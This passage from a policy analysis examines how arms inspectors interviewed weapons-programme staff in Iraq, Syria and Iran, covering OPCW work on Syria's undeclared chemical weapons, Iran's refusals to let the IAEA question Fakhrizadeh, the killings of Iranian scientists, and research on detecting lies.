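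Witnesses can invent programmes, as Curveball did, so a single admission doesn't settle the matter. It would do so in this simple model only because the model assumes that nobody admits to a programme that doesn't exist. Suppose instead that 5 per cent of witnesses would reveal a real programme and 1 per cent would invent one. An admission then raises the probability that the programme exists from 50 to about 83 per cent. If witnesses are as likely to invent a programme as to reveal one, an admission leaves the probability at 50 per cent.

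A location or a document is much better evidence than a witness's claim that nothing remains, because inspectors can examine it without first deciding whether the witness is honest. If Kamel names a farm where people hid missile moulds, inspectors can search the farm, whereas a general denial gives them no particular place to search.

### Research on detecting lies

People are poor at recognising lies by watching and listening. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined the results of experiments in which more than 24,000 people judged whether others were lying. The participants were right 54 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 50. They recognised 61 per cent of the true statements but only 47 per cent of the lies.

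Interviewers do better when they have evidence and don't reveal it at first. In *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews*, Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues (2006) had Swedish police trainees question students, some of whom had committed a mock theft. Trainees who had learned to ask about the evidence before revealing it judged about 85 per cent of the cases correctly, compared with 56 per cent for the others. The guilty students didn't know what evidence the interviewer had and tended to contradict it. UNSCOM similarly withheld information it had obtained from Iraq's foreign suppliers.

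Interviewers can also ask for details that someone can check, such as who else was present or which records would confirm the account. Nahari, Vrij and Fisher (2014) found in *Exploiting Liars' Verbal Strategies by Examining the Verifiability of Details* that liars gave fewer of these details than people telling the truth. Both methods would probably work less well against a government, which, unlike a student in an experiment, can forge a delivery note or tell a scientist's colleague to confirm his story. Iraqi officials also had years to learn what the inspectors knew.

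Polygraphs record breathing, sweating and blood pressure while a person answers questions. The US National Research Council's review, *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), concluded that tests about specific incidents could distinguish lies from truth at rates well above chance but well below perfection. Screening large groups is harder because almost everyone in them is innocent. The council imagined 10,000 employees, including ten spies, and a test more accurate than it thought likely in practice. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the spies, 1,598 innocent people would also fail. If they set it to fail only 39 innocent people, eight spies would pass.

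Inspectors would face the same problem with a personnel declaration. Suppose that ten of the 400 people on a list know about a hidden programme. At the error rates of the council's first setting, about 70 people would fail the test, and eight of them would know about the programme. Inspectors might use that result to decide whom to question again, but they could not use it to accuse anyone.

AI has not yet solved the problem. Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (In)efficacy of AI Personas in Deception Detection Experiments*, asked AI models to judge recordings of people who were lying or telling the truth. In one set of interrogations, the models recognised about 86 per cent of the lies but only about 20 per cent of the true statements. If lies and true statements were equally common, their accuracy would be about 53 per cent, no better than the human average. A judge with the same bias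 towards disbelief would have rejected most of Iraq's true denials.

AI models have improved a lot since those experiments, so the scores may be out of date. Better models would still have few cues to judge by when a witness repeats a rehearsed sentence that happens to be true. They could probably help more by comparing hundreds of transcripts with purchase records and site plans, because a contradiction is evidence even when the speaker sounds sincere.

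### Which statements carry weight

A mid-level scientist who had worked in Iraq's biological programme handed the Iraq Survey Group three vials of bacteria. A laboratory could test the contents, so the investigators didn't need to judge the scientist's character. Admissions that can be checked like this are the most useful testimony, especially if they expose the witness to blame. An admission that earns a reward and can't be checked deserves much less trust.

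Inspectors can also learn from what a witness reveals by accident. According to a former member of the programme, one Iraqi official inadvertently told UN inspectors that staff had dumped tanks of anthrax in the desert near An Nibai, northwest of Baghdad. A slip like that gives inspectors a place to dig and new questions to ask everyone who worked there.

Contradictions can show that an account is wrong without showing what happened. Iraq said it had filled five missile warheads with anthrax, but UNSCOM found traces of it in the remains of seven. Iraq then changed its account, and Bilal explained that nobody had kept records of the filling, which may well be true. Honest witnesses also contradict each other, particularly about events from years before. One man who had helped with the destruction at another site remembered three tanks of anthrax, while the range officer's log listed two. Inspectors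 should therefore treat a contradiction as a reason to look further, and be a little suspicious when many witnesses give identical accounts.

Blix thought interviews would have been the most promising approach if inspections had continued in 2003. Interviews might have led inspectors to Radwaniyah, where there was something to sample. More denials alone would have settled very little. When a scientist says the material is gone, inspectors should ask who drove it away, where they took it and who else was there.

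## Syria's former weapons staff and the gaps in its declaration

Syria is a second case in which inspectors can compare what weapons staff said before and after their government fell. In Iraq, the comparison mostly confirmed the scientists' main denial, but in Syria it contradicted what staff had said. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects under the Chemical Weapons Convention, questioned Syrian staff for a decade while Bashar al-Assad was president. Since rebels overthrew him in December 2024, it has questioned former staff again and found weapons that his government never declared.

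### The 2013 declaration

In August 2013 rockets filled with sarin, a nerve agent, killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. The United States and its allies threatened air strikes. Under pressure from both Washington and Moscow, Syria agreed to join the OPCW and hand over its chemical weapons to avert the strikes (Euronews, *OPCW reinstates Syria’s voting rights, citing 'significant change in circumstances'*, 2026). It acceded to the Convention on 14 September.

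Syria then had about a month to declare its chemical weapons and related facilities. A declaration under the Convention covers things and places, so Syria did not have to name the people who had worked on them. OPCW experts who went to Damascus that October found officials cooperative, according to OPCW (2013). The declared chemicals left the country in 2014 and were destroyed abroad. The OPCW also confirmed that all 27 production facilities Syria had declared had been destroyed.

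All this applied only to what Syria had chosen to declare. Al-Bab (2025), a website on Middle Eastern politics, notes that some people on social media took the OPCW's certification as proof that Syria had no chemical weapons left. OPCW staff had already noticed gaps and inconsistencies in the declaration. In April 2014 the director-general set up a Declaration Assessment Team to resolve them by meeting Syrian experts, visiting sites, taking samples, collecting documents and interviewing people involved in the programme.

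### What the team could demand

Security Council resolution 2118, adopted in September 2013, gave the OPCW something close to an interview right. Syria had to accept the personnel the OPCW sent and allow "immediate and unfettered access to individuals" whom the OPCW had grounds to consider important to its work. This went further than the Convention's interview clause, which covers staff at the site under inspection. But the resolution set no terms for the privacy or location of interviews, although the Council had set both for Iraq eleven years earlier. It also did not entitle the OPCW to a list of the programme's staff, so the team had to work out for itself whom to ask for.

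The resolution threatened Syria with coercive measures if it did not comply, but the Council would have had to vote on them, and Russia, Assad's ally, could have vetoed them. In practice, the team therefore depended on Syria's consent at every step. Syria issued the visas, controlled the sites and decided whether to produce a witness.

OPCW's *Declaration Assessment Team* reports 25 visits to Syria and more than 70 interviews with people involved in the programme, about three per visit. In Iraq, the IAEA had expected to interview about 100 key people a year. The team also held more than 150 technical meetings with experts from the Syrian National Authority, the government office that dealt with the OPCW. Those experts may have known a great deal, but they represented the government that had written the declaration.

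### How Syria's account changed

The team's work led Syria to acknowledge omissions that included a production facility, four research and development facilities, several thousand munitions and research on five chemical warfare agents. Al-Bab says some of the omissions may have been unintentional. That is plausible for a small laboratory, but less so for thousands of munitions.

Sampling helped bring some of the research to light. Reuters reported in May 2015 that OPCW samples from an undeclared military research site had tested positive for chemicals needed to make sarin and VX. Syrian officials could dispute what a document meant or what a witness remembered, but they had to give some explanation of how the chemicals got there. The OPCW credits the later admissions about research to the team's work as a whole, so the samples were probably only one reason for them.

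Syria resisted longer over a production plant that it had declared but said it had never used. In 2020 the OPCW concluded, from samples and other material gathered since 2014, that staff had made nerve agents there or loaded them into weapons. It asked Syria to declare the types and quantities of these agents. Inspectors had known about the building for years but lacked a truthful account of the work done inside it, and Assad's government never gave one that the OPCW could accept.

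In a third change, Syria acknowledged using up large quantities of munitions and precursors, the chemicals from which agents are made, in weapons tests. This admission may also have helped Syria, because a government doesn't have to show inspectors material that its staff have already used in tests. Samples from a test range may show which agent the testers used, but they are a poor guide to whether they used 50 kilograms or 500. Iraq's story about growth media lost in burned-down clinics had served a similar purpose, though it was easier to disprove.

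In 2016 Ahmet Üzümcü, then the OPCW's director-general, complained that many of Syria's answers were "not scientifically or technically plausible". New information from Damascus often changed the earlier story instead of completing it. Iraq's officials had admitted to about as much as they thought the inspectors knew, and Syria seems to have done much the same.

### Visas, delays and missing papers

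By September 2021 Syria had amended its declaration 17 times, and 20 issues were still open, according to Al-Bab (2021). Each amendment was a small success for the inspectors, but after so many, nobody could treat the latest version as final.

That April the OPCW's members had suspended Syria's voting rights, after investigators found that Syrian forces had repeatedly used poison gas. They had never done this to a member before. They hoped the suspension would encourage cooperation, but Al-Bab reports that Syria became less cooperative in several ways.

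Syria refused a visa to the team's lead technical expert, and the OPCW would not send the team without its full membership, so the 25th round of consultations stalled. Refusing a visa prevents an interview as effectively as a witness's silence, and the government doesn't have to reveal which witness it is worried about. Syria denied obstructing the round and, in a statement published by the OPCW (2023), said it had supported the inspectors' work "with sincerity and in good faith".

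The team also had few documents to check what people told it. It lists more than 100 obtained from Syria, which is not many for a programme that ran for over four decades.

Between 2014 and September 2025, the OPCW raised 26 issues with Syria's declaration and resolved seven, according to *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2025), one of its monthly reports. The remaining 19 involved large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria might not have declared or that the OPCW could not verify.

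### New authorities who did not know

Syria's new authorities let the OPCW in quickly. In February 2025 its director-general went to Damascus with a plan for an inventory of the programme, which was to cover people as well as sites, munitions and documents (UN Geneva, 2025). In March a team visited five locations, including some that Assad's government had never declared. Some of them had already been looted or bombed, according to anonymous sources in The Star's *Chemical weapons inspectors granted access to Assad-era sites in Syria, say sources* (2025).

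Syria's new rulers had not run the chemical weapons programme, and they told the OPCW that they did not know enough to identify what Assad's government had left out of its declaration. For ten years, the inspectors had dealt with officials who presumably knew the answers but would not give them. The new officials were willing to help, but both they and the inspectors needed the former staff to fill the gaps.

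Between 18 August and 2 September 2025 an OPCW team interviewed experts from the former National Authority and obtained information that nobody had previously disclosed to it. The team also visited four undeclared locations, which interviews and other sources linked to the weapons programme. The National Authority had represented Assad's government in the technical meetings. The experts interviewed in 2025 may not have been the people who attended those meetings, but at least some people in the office seem to have known more than it told the OPCW.

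The effect of the witnesses' testimony is hard to isolate because the sites and archives opened at about the same time as they began to talk. The witnesses also had a reason to please the new government. Still, the new information included details that inspectors could check.

### The cylinders near Aleppo

Former weapons experts also told the OPCW in August 2025 about a location near Aleppo with undeclared containers for storing precursors and 75 undeclared cylinders that might count as chemical weapons. According to the OPCW's February 2026 report, inspectors did not arrive until 27 January 2026 because the area was dangerous and the visit took months to arrange. They found that more than a dozen of the containers were empty and the cylinders were gone.

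Syrian officials first said they did not know where the cylinders were. The next day they said that someone had removed them on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. Inspectors went to the scrapyard and saw pieces that might have come from gas cylinders. The army opened an investigation.

On 10 December, two weeks before the cylinders disappeared, the OPCW had asked the new authorities to record any movement of equipment at suspected sites. The removal could have been due to theft, confusion or deliberate concealment. The new government had little obvious reason to protect Assad's weapons and had helped to arrange the visit, so it may have been wrong to assume concealment, as most outsiders would have done under his rule.

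The experts' account remained fairly credible after the episode. Inspectors found the containers, and the officials' explanation implied that the cylinders had been there. But even good testimony about an object soon loses value if the object can be moved, and after a five-month wait the OPCW had lost its best chance to learn what the cylinders had held.

### The list of 23 names

In October 2025 the OPCW sent Syria a list of former programme staff and other relevant people it wanted to interview. The inspectors wrote this list rather than the state because, after eleven years of work, they knew more about the old programme's staff than the new government did.

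On 15 January 2026 the authorities replied that 11 of the 23 people were available, according to the OPCW's report that month. The other 12 may have been dead, abroad, in hiding or in prison. Under Assad, inspectors would have had good reason to suspect that the government was keeping an "unavailable" witness from them. The new authorities may have been unable to find some of these people after a long civil war.

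The interviews went slowly. In February the OPCW held three interviews with experts it had already questioned in August. Its staff left Syria on 17 March because of the regional war that followed the American and Israeli attack on Iran, and did not resume deployments until the spring. The OPCW had also complained in January that it still lacked office space in Damascus suitable for confidential work. Even a friendly government with no wish to listen in can therefore fail to provide private interviews.

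### The weapons found in May 2026

In early May 2026 an OPCW team visited several high-priority undeclared locations in Syria's northern coastal and central regions. It found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, as well as chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. The OPCW reported this on 24 May, while the team was still at work. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that some of the rockets were the type used at Ghouta.

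UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that Russia's delegate to the Security Council questioned how quickly the OPCW seemed to be assigning blame and said it had "long ago compromised itself". The new government did gain from the discovery. SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, argues that cooperation presents Syria as a responsible partner and helps it seek sanctions relief and money for reconstruction. But a motive to cooperate is not evidence that the weapons were planted, and Syria had to declare them and destroy them under OPCW supervision.

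Syria amended its declaration again. The additions included another production facility, two storage facilities, a newly discovered chemical used to make nerve agents, and empty munitions, according to *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability* (Hammoud, 2026), from the Syrian state news agency SANA. OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 bombs in August. Sabrina Dallafior, the OPCW's director-general, gave that figure to its members in November, according to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), also from SANA. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) says "at least 42". The OPCW had not verified the destruction of any declared Syrian chemical weapons since 2014.

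Dallafior said that in early November a team had also identified what it believed to be equipment for making or using chemical weapons. *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026) reports that a Syrian minister announced the destruction of a first chemical missile that month. It is unclear whether this missile was separate from the 42 bombs.

On 9 July the OPCW's members restored Syria's voting rights, citing "a significant change in circumstances" (L'Orient Today, 2026). As of late May, Syria had not completed any of the steps the OPCW had originally set as conditions for restoring them. The members rewarded cooperation before the declaration was complete, whereas Iraq in the 1990s had little reason to expect that candour would end the sanctions.

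### People, places and papers

The OPCW rarely discloses who or what led it to a particular site, perhaps partly to protect its witnesses, so the contribution of testimony is clear in only some cases.

| What inspectors learned | Reported role of testimony | Physical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Four undeclared locations visited in August 2025 may be linked to the programme | Interviews helped to identify the link | One sample taken |
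| Containers and 75 cylinders near Aleppo | Former experts described them | Empty containers, possible fragments in a scrapyard |
| Buried barrels contained chemical warfare agents | None reported | Samples showed two agents |
| Undeclared bombs and rockets, May 2026 | None reported | Inspectors found the weapons |

The barrels are the best example of a question that a witness could not have settled alone. Samples from August 2025 contained one chemical warfare agent and a product of its decay. Inspectors took four more samples in January 2026 and found another agent. A former employee might have known where the barrels were but not what was in them, or might have remembered only one of the two agents.

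Judging by the published record, the May discovery seems to have relied more on site visits and documents than on witnesses. The OPCW and the Syrian authorities had discussed high-priority locations near the coast since October 2025, and Syrian reconnaissance teams had visited four suspected sites in that area. Someone must have suggested those sites, perhaps a former soldier, a foreign intelligence agency or a clerk who had kept a file.

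In January 2026 the OPCW thought that at least two of the locations it had visited might need to be declared under the Convention. By March the number had risen to at least four. The OPCW credited samples, interviews and documents together, which seems right because each makes the others more useful. If a sample shows that an agent was present, a former technician may be able to explain when people worked with it and where they took it.

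Documents are now by far the largest source of material. The OPCW reported in April 2026 that the authorities had handed over more than 50,000 pages, and in June Syria's UN ambassador put the figure at more than 60,000. *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program* (Jeles, SANA, 2026) gives the largest figure, quoting the head of a Syrian documentation centre, but that figure counts documents, not pages, and the OPCW's own total is safer to cite.

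OPCW staff have to register and analyse each document, which the organisation says takes expertise specific to the Syrian case. This work may explain why the OPCW's official count had not changed by May 2026, when it still listed 26 issues, seven of them resolved. Inspectors can close an issue only when the quantities add up, so it can stay open long after they have learned a good deal about it. Syria's former weapons staff could speed this up by explaining what an abbreviation means or which ledger recorded losses.

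Large gaps will probably remain in Syria's declaration. The OPCW has information that more than 100 locations beyond the 26 declared may have been involved in the programme, and by May 2026 it had visited just over 20 sites. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told Arms Control Today that he did not believe Syria could produce a "100-percent accurate declaration".

### Fear of prosecution

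In May 2026 Katoub said that Syria had detained 18 people over the weapons programme. They included technical, military and political officials, according to a Reuters interview republished by Hit 96.7. The authorities did not publish their names. The National (2026) reports that several had been major generals and at least four were under European, British or American sanctions.

These arrests make sense as justice. The Syrian documentation centre's director puts the toll of chemical attacks at 3,234 dead and more than 14,000 injured, and Katoub has called accountability "a measure of nonrecurrence". But the arrests may also lead a chemist who helped to fill bombs to decide that it is safest to avoid inspectors.

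The OPCW's structure gives a witness another reason to hesitate. In June 2025 it put three jobs in one office, which now checks the declaration, establishes whether attacks took place and identifies the perpetrators. The OPCW must also pass information from the search for perpetrators to a UN body that helps prepare prosecutions. An interviewer asking only where the precursors went therefore works alongside colleagues investigating who ordered an attack. Sharing evidence between them saves time and may catch contradictions, but to the witness, a question about storage could lead to a criminal case.

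In December 2025 the OPCW also asked Syria for interviews and other material from Syria's own investigations. If those interviews were with detainees, they may contain a lot of useful detail, but the detainees had strong reasons to blame their superiors and could also offer information in the hope of leniency. As in Iraq, information that leads to a place inspectors can search is much more useful than an accusation against a dead general.

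It is unknown how many Syrian specialists have stayed silent for fear of trial. At least some will talk, since the experts interviewed in August 2025 were willing to return six months later. But staff who dealt with the OPCW probably risk less by talking than staff who mixed sarin or loaded it onto aircraft, and the second group would know most about missing weapons. In Iraq, talk of trials drove many witnesses away from the Iraq Survey Group.

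One remedy would be to promise that prosecutors will not use a witness's own statements to inspectors against him. They could still charge him on other evidence, so this would not be an amnesty. The promise would most help junior staff, who know about deliveries and storage but gave no orders. It would help generals less, and victims might reasonably object if it made any conviction harder. It would also have to bind both Syrian and foreign courts, because a former official who flees to Europe can face trial there.

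The captured papers may make some witnesses more willing to talk. The documentation centre's director says the papers describe the roles of staff at research centres and identify people who ordered attacks. People already named in them gain little by hiding their part in the programme, and may want to give their own version before someone else does. Those not named in any document still have good reason to stay silent, and inspectors have no other record of what they did.

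## Iran's refusals and the danger to named scientists

Iran's nuclear specialists have had to fear assassination whether or not they talk to inspectors, while Syria's former weapons staff risk prosecution if they talk. Attackers have killed well over a dozen of the Iranian specialists since 2010, and for part of that time the IAEA was asking Iran for access to people who might know about suspected weapons work. The best known of these people was Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a physicist in the defence ministry. The agency never interviewed him, and he died in an ambush in 2020.

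### What safeguards law says about people

Iran, like most countries without nuclear weapons, has a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. It must declare its nuclear material and the places where it uses that material, and inspectors check the records, take measurements and monitor the material with seals and cameras. Under an Additional Protocol, which is voluntary, a government declares more of its nuclear industry and research and lets inspectors visit more places at short notice. Neither document gives inspectors a general right to question individuals or obliges a state to list its specialists.

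The agency's founding Statute provides for access to anyone whose job involves safeguarded material, equipment or facilities. But in practice states have accepted inspection on the narrower terms of their safeguards agreements, and an engineer who designs detonators may never handle anything under safeguards.

The IAEA therefore had to ask for interviews as a favour. In *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors* (2005), ElBaradei acknowledged that Iran was giving the access to material and places that the agreement and the protocol required. He still wanted to see "a number of additional individuals", and argued that Iran's two decades of concealment justified going further than either document required. In September 2005 the agency's Board urged Iran to allow this access. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic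 Republic of Iran* (2005) lists access to individuals among measures that "extend beyond the formal requirements" of both documents.

The Security Council turned the request into an obligation in June 2010. Resolution 1929 required Iran to provide access without delay to "all sites, equipment, persons and documents" that the agency asked for, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2011). This was broader than anything in safeguards law, but it did not specify whether interviews would be private or where they would take place.

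The obligation lasted about five years. In July 2015 the Council adopted resolution 2231, which endorsed a nuclear deal between Iran and six powers and provided for the end of resolution 1929. Iran now had to cooperate fully "as the IAEA requests" to resolve the outstanding issues. That could cover an interview, but the new resolution, unlike resolution 1929, did not explicitly mention access to persons.

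### The interviews Iran allowed and refused

Iran did let the IAEA question some people. After promising full disclosure in October 2003, it made individuals available for interviews. ElBaradei welcomed further interviews in November 2005, in a statement published by the Acronym Institute. In October 2007, an IAEA team spent five days in Tehran reviewing documents and interviewing officials from the programme to build two types of uranium centrifuge, according to an agency report published by the Acronym Institute. That November, the agency judged that Iran had given it sufficient access to individuals.

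Those interviews mostly concerned uranium enrichment, which Iran admitted and called peaceful. It denied ever trying to design a weapon, and producing a witness to that work would have undermined the denial. By March 2007 Iran had refused to let the agency question Fakhrizadeh about the Physics Research Centre, a defence organisation he had once headed. The refusal appears beside his name in an annex to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1747* (2007), which put him under sanctions.

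Much of the agency's evidence about weapons came from more than a thousand pages of documents a member state had supplied. They described work on uranium compounds, high explosives and a missile warhead. In 2008 Iran replied with a 117-page assessment that dismissed the documents as forged but confirmed some of the names of people, places and organisations in them. An inspector who asks about a named scientist can therefore learn something even without meeting him, because the government may confirm that he exists and where he works while denying everything else.

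The IAEA reported in 2011 that Iran had not engaged on the matter "in any substantive way" since August 2008, and that many of its earlier answers were "imprecise and/or incomplete". Iran had "not been willing to engage in discussion" about a system for setting off explosives evenly around a bomb's core. The agency named Fakhrizadeh as executive officer of the AMAD Plan, the programme under which most of the suspected work took place until senior officials halted it in late 2003.

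The agency could not question the people it wanted to inside Iran, so it looked for witnesses elsewhere. In 2007 it interviewed a member of the smuggling network that had supplied Iran's centrifuge technology, who said that Iran had also received design information for a nuclear explosive. It also met a foreign explosives expert who had worked in Iran from about 1996 to 2002. He and two other sources confirmed that he had been there. Iran confirmed it too in 2015, but said he had come to help make tiny industrial diamonds. Both witnesses were useful but settled little, and by 2015 the agency had found no Iranian activity that it could trace directly to the network's weapon design.

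### Closing the inquiry without Fakhrizadeh

On 14 July 2015 the IAEA and Iran signed a "Road-map" for resolving all outstanding questions by the end of the year. Iran would answer in writing, the agency would send follow-up questions, and experts from both sides would meet in Tehran. The text, reprinted in the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015), contains no clause on interviews.

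The two sides met on seven days in September and October. The agency did not publish the names of the Iranian experts, some of whom may have done the work being discussed. But Iran chose them, and the assessment records no interview with Fakhrizadeh. When the agency asked about published calculations relevant to a bomb, Iran attributed them to a named individual's doctoral research and showed inspectors the thesis. Interviewing that person would have let inspectors ask follow-up questions.

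The IAEA recorded several other partial answers and refusals, and reached conclusions anyway:

| Subject | Iran's response | The agency's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation of the work | Denied any coordinated weapons programme | Iran had a suitable organisation before the end of 2003 |
| Uranium metal parts | Denied work specific to nuclear devices and "was not willing to discuss any similar activities" | No activity directly traceable to the smuggling network's design |
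| Explosives research and the Parchin military site | Said that a building there stored chemicals, and on its research capabilities "did not provide any clarification" | Samples and satellite images did not support Iran's account of the building |
| Computer models of explosions | Said that it was "not in a position to discuss" military work on conventional explosives | Iran had modelled a nuclear explosive before 2004 and between 2005 and 2009 |

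The refusal to discuss computer models is the hardest to judge. Conventional and nuclear warheads share some physics, so even a government with no nuclear weapons programme would hesitate to let an explosives specialist talk freely. A treaty can reduce the problem by limiting what inspectors can ask, but those limits would also give a cheating government an excuse to stop an interview.

The agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort before the end of 2003, that some work continued later, and that none of it went beyond feasibility studies and acquiring certain skills. It found no credible sign of such work after 2009. The Board closed its inquiry on 15 December 2015. By then Iran had promised to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief, and the governments that had negotiated the deal were reluctant to delay it over an interview.

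An interview with Fakhrizadeh could have helped inspectors, even though he would probably have repeated his government's denials. The agency had information that AMAD staff stayed on after the 2003 halt to write up their work. Inspectors could have asked him who wrote those reports and where they went, and even a false answer would have given them something to check. In January 2018 Israeli agents took a large archive of the programme's papers from a warehouse in Tehran, which shows that there were records to find.

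### The killings

Between January 2010 and January 2012, attackers killed four men linked to Iran's nuclear work. Bombs killed the physicist Masoud Alimohammadi, the nuclear engineer Majid Shahriari, and Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, who worked at the Natanz enrichment plant. Gunmen shot the electrical engineer Darioush Rezaeinejad. Another scientist, Fereydoun Abbasi, survived a bomb on the day Shahriari died. He later ran Iran's atomic energy organisation and, in 2011, exchanged letters with the IAEA about the unanswered questions.

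Fakhrizadeh was killed on 27 November 2020 on a road east of Tehran. Iran blamed Israel for all these killings, and most outside experts agreed, but Israel did not formally claim them at the time.

In June 2025 Israel openly killed scientists, including Abbasi, in a 12-day bombing campaign that the United States joined. Israel announced that it had targeted nuclear specialists as well as buildings. Later that month, Joshua Zarka, Israel's ambassador to France, said at least 14 scientists had been killed.

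### The dispute over leaked names

Iranian officials say that information from inspectors reached the people who killed Iran's scientists. In June 2025 Iranian state media cited documents, supposedly taken from Israel, as proof that the IAEA had given Israel the names of scientists whom Israel later killed. Outsiders have not authenticated the documents. In November 2026 Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, accused Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, of passing sensitive information to Iran's enemies, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *İran*. Eslami himself was named on a Security Council sanctions list in 2008.

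The IAEA says it protects what states tell it, as its safeguards agreements require. But that requirement doesn't prove that nobody has broken it, and Iran can cite American intelligence-gathering through UNSCOM in Iraq. The IAEA also published some of this information itself. Its 2011 report named Fakhrizadeh, his post and the Tehran site he had moved to that February.

That last detail both supports and weakens Iran's charge. It weakens the charge because the agency wrote that it had learned of the move from a member state, so at least one government was already tracking Fakhrizadeh's workplace. Governments had also given the agency information about the foreign travel of people allegedly involved in the programme. From 2018 Israel also had the stolen archive, and its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told a television audience to remember Fakhrizadeh's name.

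The four men killed between 2010 and 2012 were not on the Security Council's sanctions lists, so their killers needed another source, such as a spy, an intercepted telephone call or a leak from Vienna. But Israel has also found people whom nuclear inspectors would not have helped it locate. It killed senior military commanders in June 2025, and the American and Israeli strikes that began on 28 February 2026 killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The scientists' deaths can be explained without a leak, though the public evidence can't rule one out.

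Inspectors now face threats as well. Bürge reports in *Europäer verurteilen Drohungen gegen IAEA-Chef Grossi* that France, Germany and Britain condemned an Iranian newspaper's call for violence against IAEA chief Grossi.

### Access in late 2026

In June 2026 Grossi said the agency would inspect the bombed sites under a memorandum the parties had signed, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, İran'daki nükleer tesislerin Ajans müfettişlerince denetleneceğini bildirdi*. By mid-November it had not inspected them. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*, reports that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under the threat of American attack. Its envoy argued that blaming Iran for the lost monitoring would be blaming the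 victim, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

At the Board's November meeting the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". They reportedly want inspectors back at the bombed sites and want to know what happened to Iran's highly enriched uranium, which Associated Press puts at 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 per cent. The reports do not mention interviews. There may be a legal basis for demanding them, because in September 2025 Britain, France and Germany used a procedure in resolution 2231 to restore the earlier Council resolutions, including the one on access to "persons". Iran, Russia and China rejected the move.

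The uranium is the most urgent danger, so it makes sense to put it first, and witnesses could help find it. The agency told its members in November that it "does not know" exactly where Iran's newest declared enrichment plant, at Isfahan, is. Iran announced the plant in June 2025, and inspectors had to cancel their first visit because the bombing began on the day it was planned for. The people who built the plant know where it is, and somebody knows whether any uranium went there.

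The United States has offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. Iran complained about the offer in a letter to the IAEA and stressed that the agency's information must be kept confidential. A reward that large could attract a real witness, but it would also attract fabricators like Curveball. It also gives Iran's security services a reason to suspect any specialist who meets a foreigner, including an inspector.

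### A list of witnesses is also a list of targets

An assassin could pick targets from the same full personnel declaration that inspectors would use to decide whom to question. Iraq raised this objection in 1991, when it was hard to distinguish from an excuse. After the killings of scientists in Iran, an honest government has good reason to raise it.

The danger also grows with the list's value to inspectors, because the specialists most worth tracking are the ones whose deaths would most damage a programme. A list of easily replaced technicians would be safer to hand over, but inspectors would learn less from it about what the state can do.

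Fear of assassination makes a refusal harder to interpret because it gives honest states a reason to refuse too. Suppose inspectors think a hidden programme is as likely as not, and that a state hiding one would refuse to hand over a full personnel list nine times in ten. If an honest state would refuse two times in ten, a refusal raises the probability of a hidden programme from 50 to about 82 per cent. If fear of assassination makes honest states refuse eight times in ten, a refusal raises it to only about 53 per cent. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how killing scientists damages verification even in countries where nobody has been attacked.

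Iran never gave inspectors a full list of its scientists, yet Israel still found and killed some of them. A government could conclude that a declaration adds little danger for specialists whom foreign intelligence services already know. That is probably true of someone as prominent as Fakhrizadeh, but it doesn't apply to a younger engineer who is unknown outside the program. Inspectors would also learn most from the names that no intelligence service has. A treaty could restrict who sees the list, as one covering chip workers would also need to do, but a government under threat of attack would still have to trust every person allowed to read it.

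## Why states rarely accept such access unless they are forced to

Most governments would hesitate to let foreign inspectors question their specialists even if nobody was killing scientists. The states that granted the broadest rights over people did so under extreme pressure, Iraq after losing a war and Syria while it faced air strikes. Kelley, an American weapons engineer who worked for the IAEA in South Africa, Iraq and Libya, writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) that inspectors had far more rights in Iraq than anywhere else since Germany in 1945. The German case was more extreme, because Britain held ten captured nuclear scientists in a country house for about six months and secretly recorded their conversations.

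Pressure has often failed, though. In 1993 North Korea refused a special inspection, a rarely used procedure in which the IAEA demands more access than routine inspections allow. Iran never let inspectors interview Fakhrizadeh. *Sanctions with Inspectors* argues that threats work only if the target believes that giving in will end the punishment. Iraqi leaders came to doubt this, and they feared that each new admission would anger Washington and embarrass the governments defending them at the UN. In the spring of 1991, Hussein Kamel told Jaffar, who was preparing Iraq's nuclear declaration, to write only about activities "that are known already".

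Force does not guarantee access. The best evidence on whether states ever grant it without force comes from South Africa and Libya, which opened secret programmes without first losing a war.

### South Africa

South Africa built six nuclear devices and part of a seventh. It dismantled them and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, but kept the programme secret until President F. W. de Klerk announced it on 24 March 1993. It then invited the IAEA to check that the weapons were gone.

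South Africa was under political pressure, though nobody was threatening to bomb it and it had not broken its agreements with the IAEA. According to the website Nuclear Weapon Archive, inspectors had found about 400 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, which the government was not obliged to explain, and by late 1992 the African National Congress was pressing for full disclosure before the country's first all-race elections. Growing international scrutiny had made the government's silence untenable, according to South African History Online.

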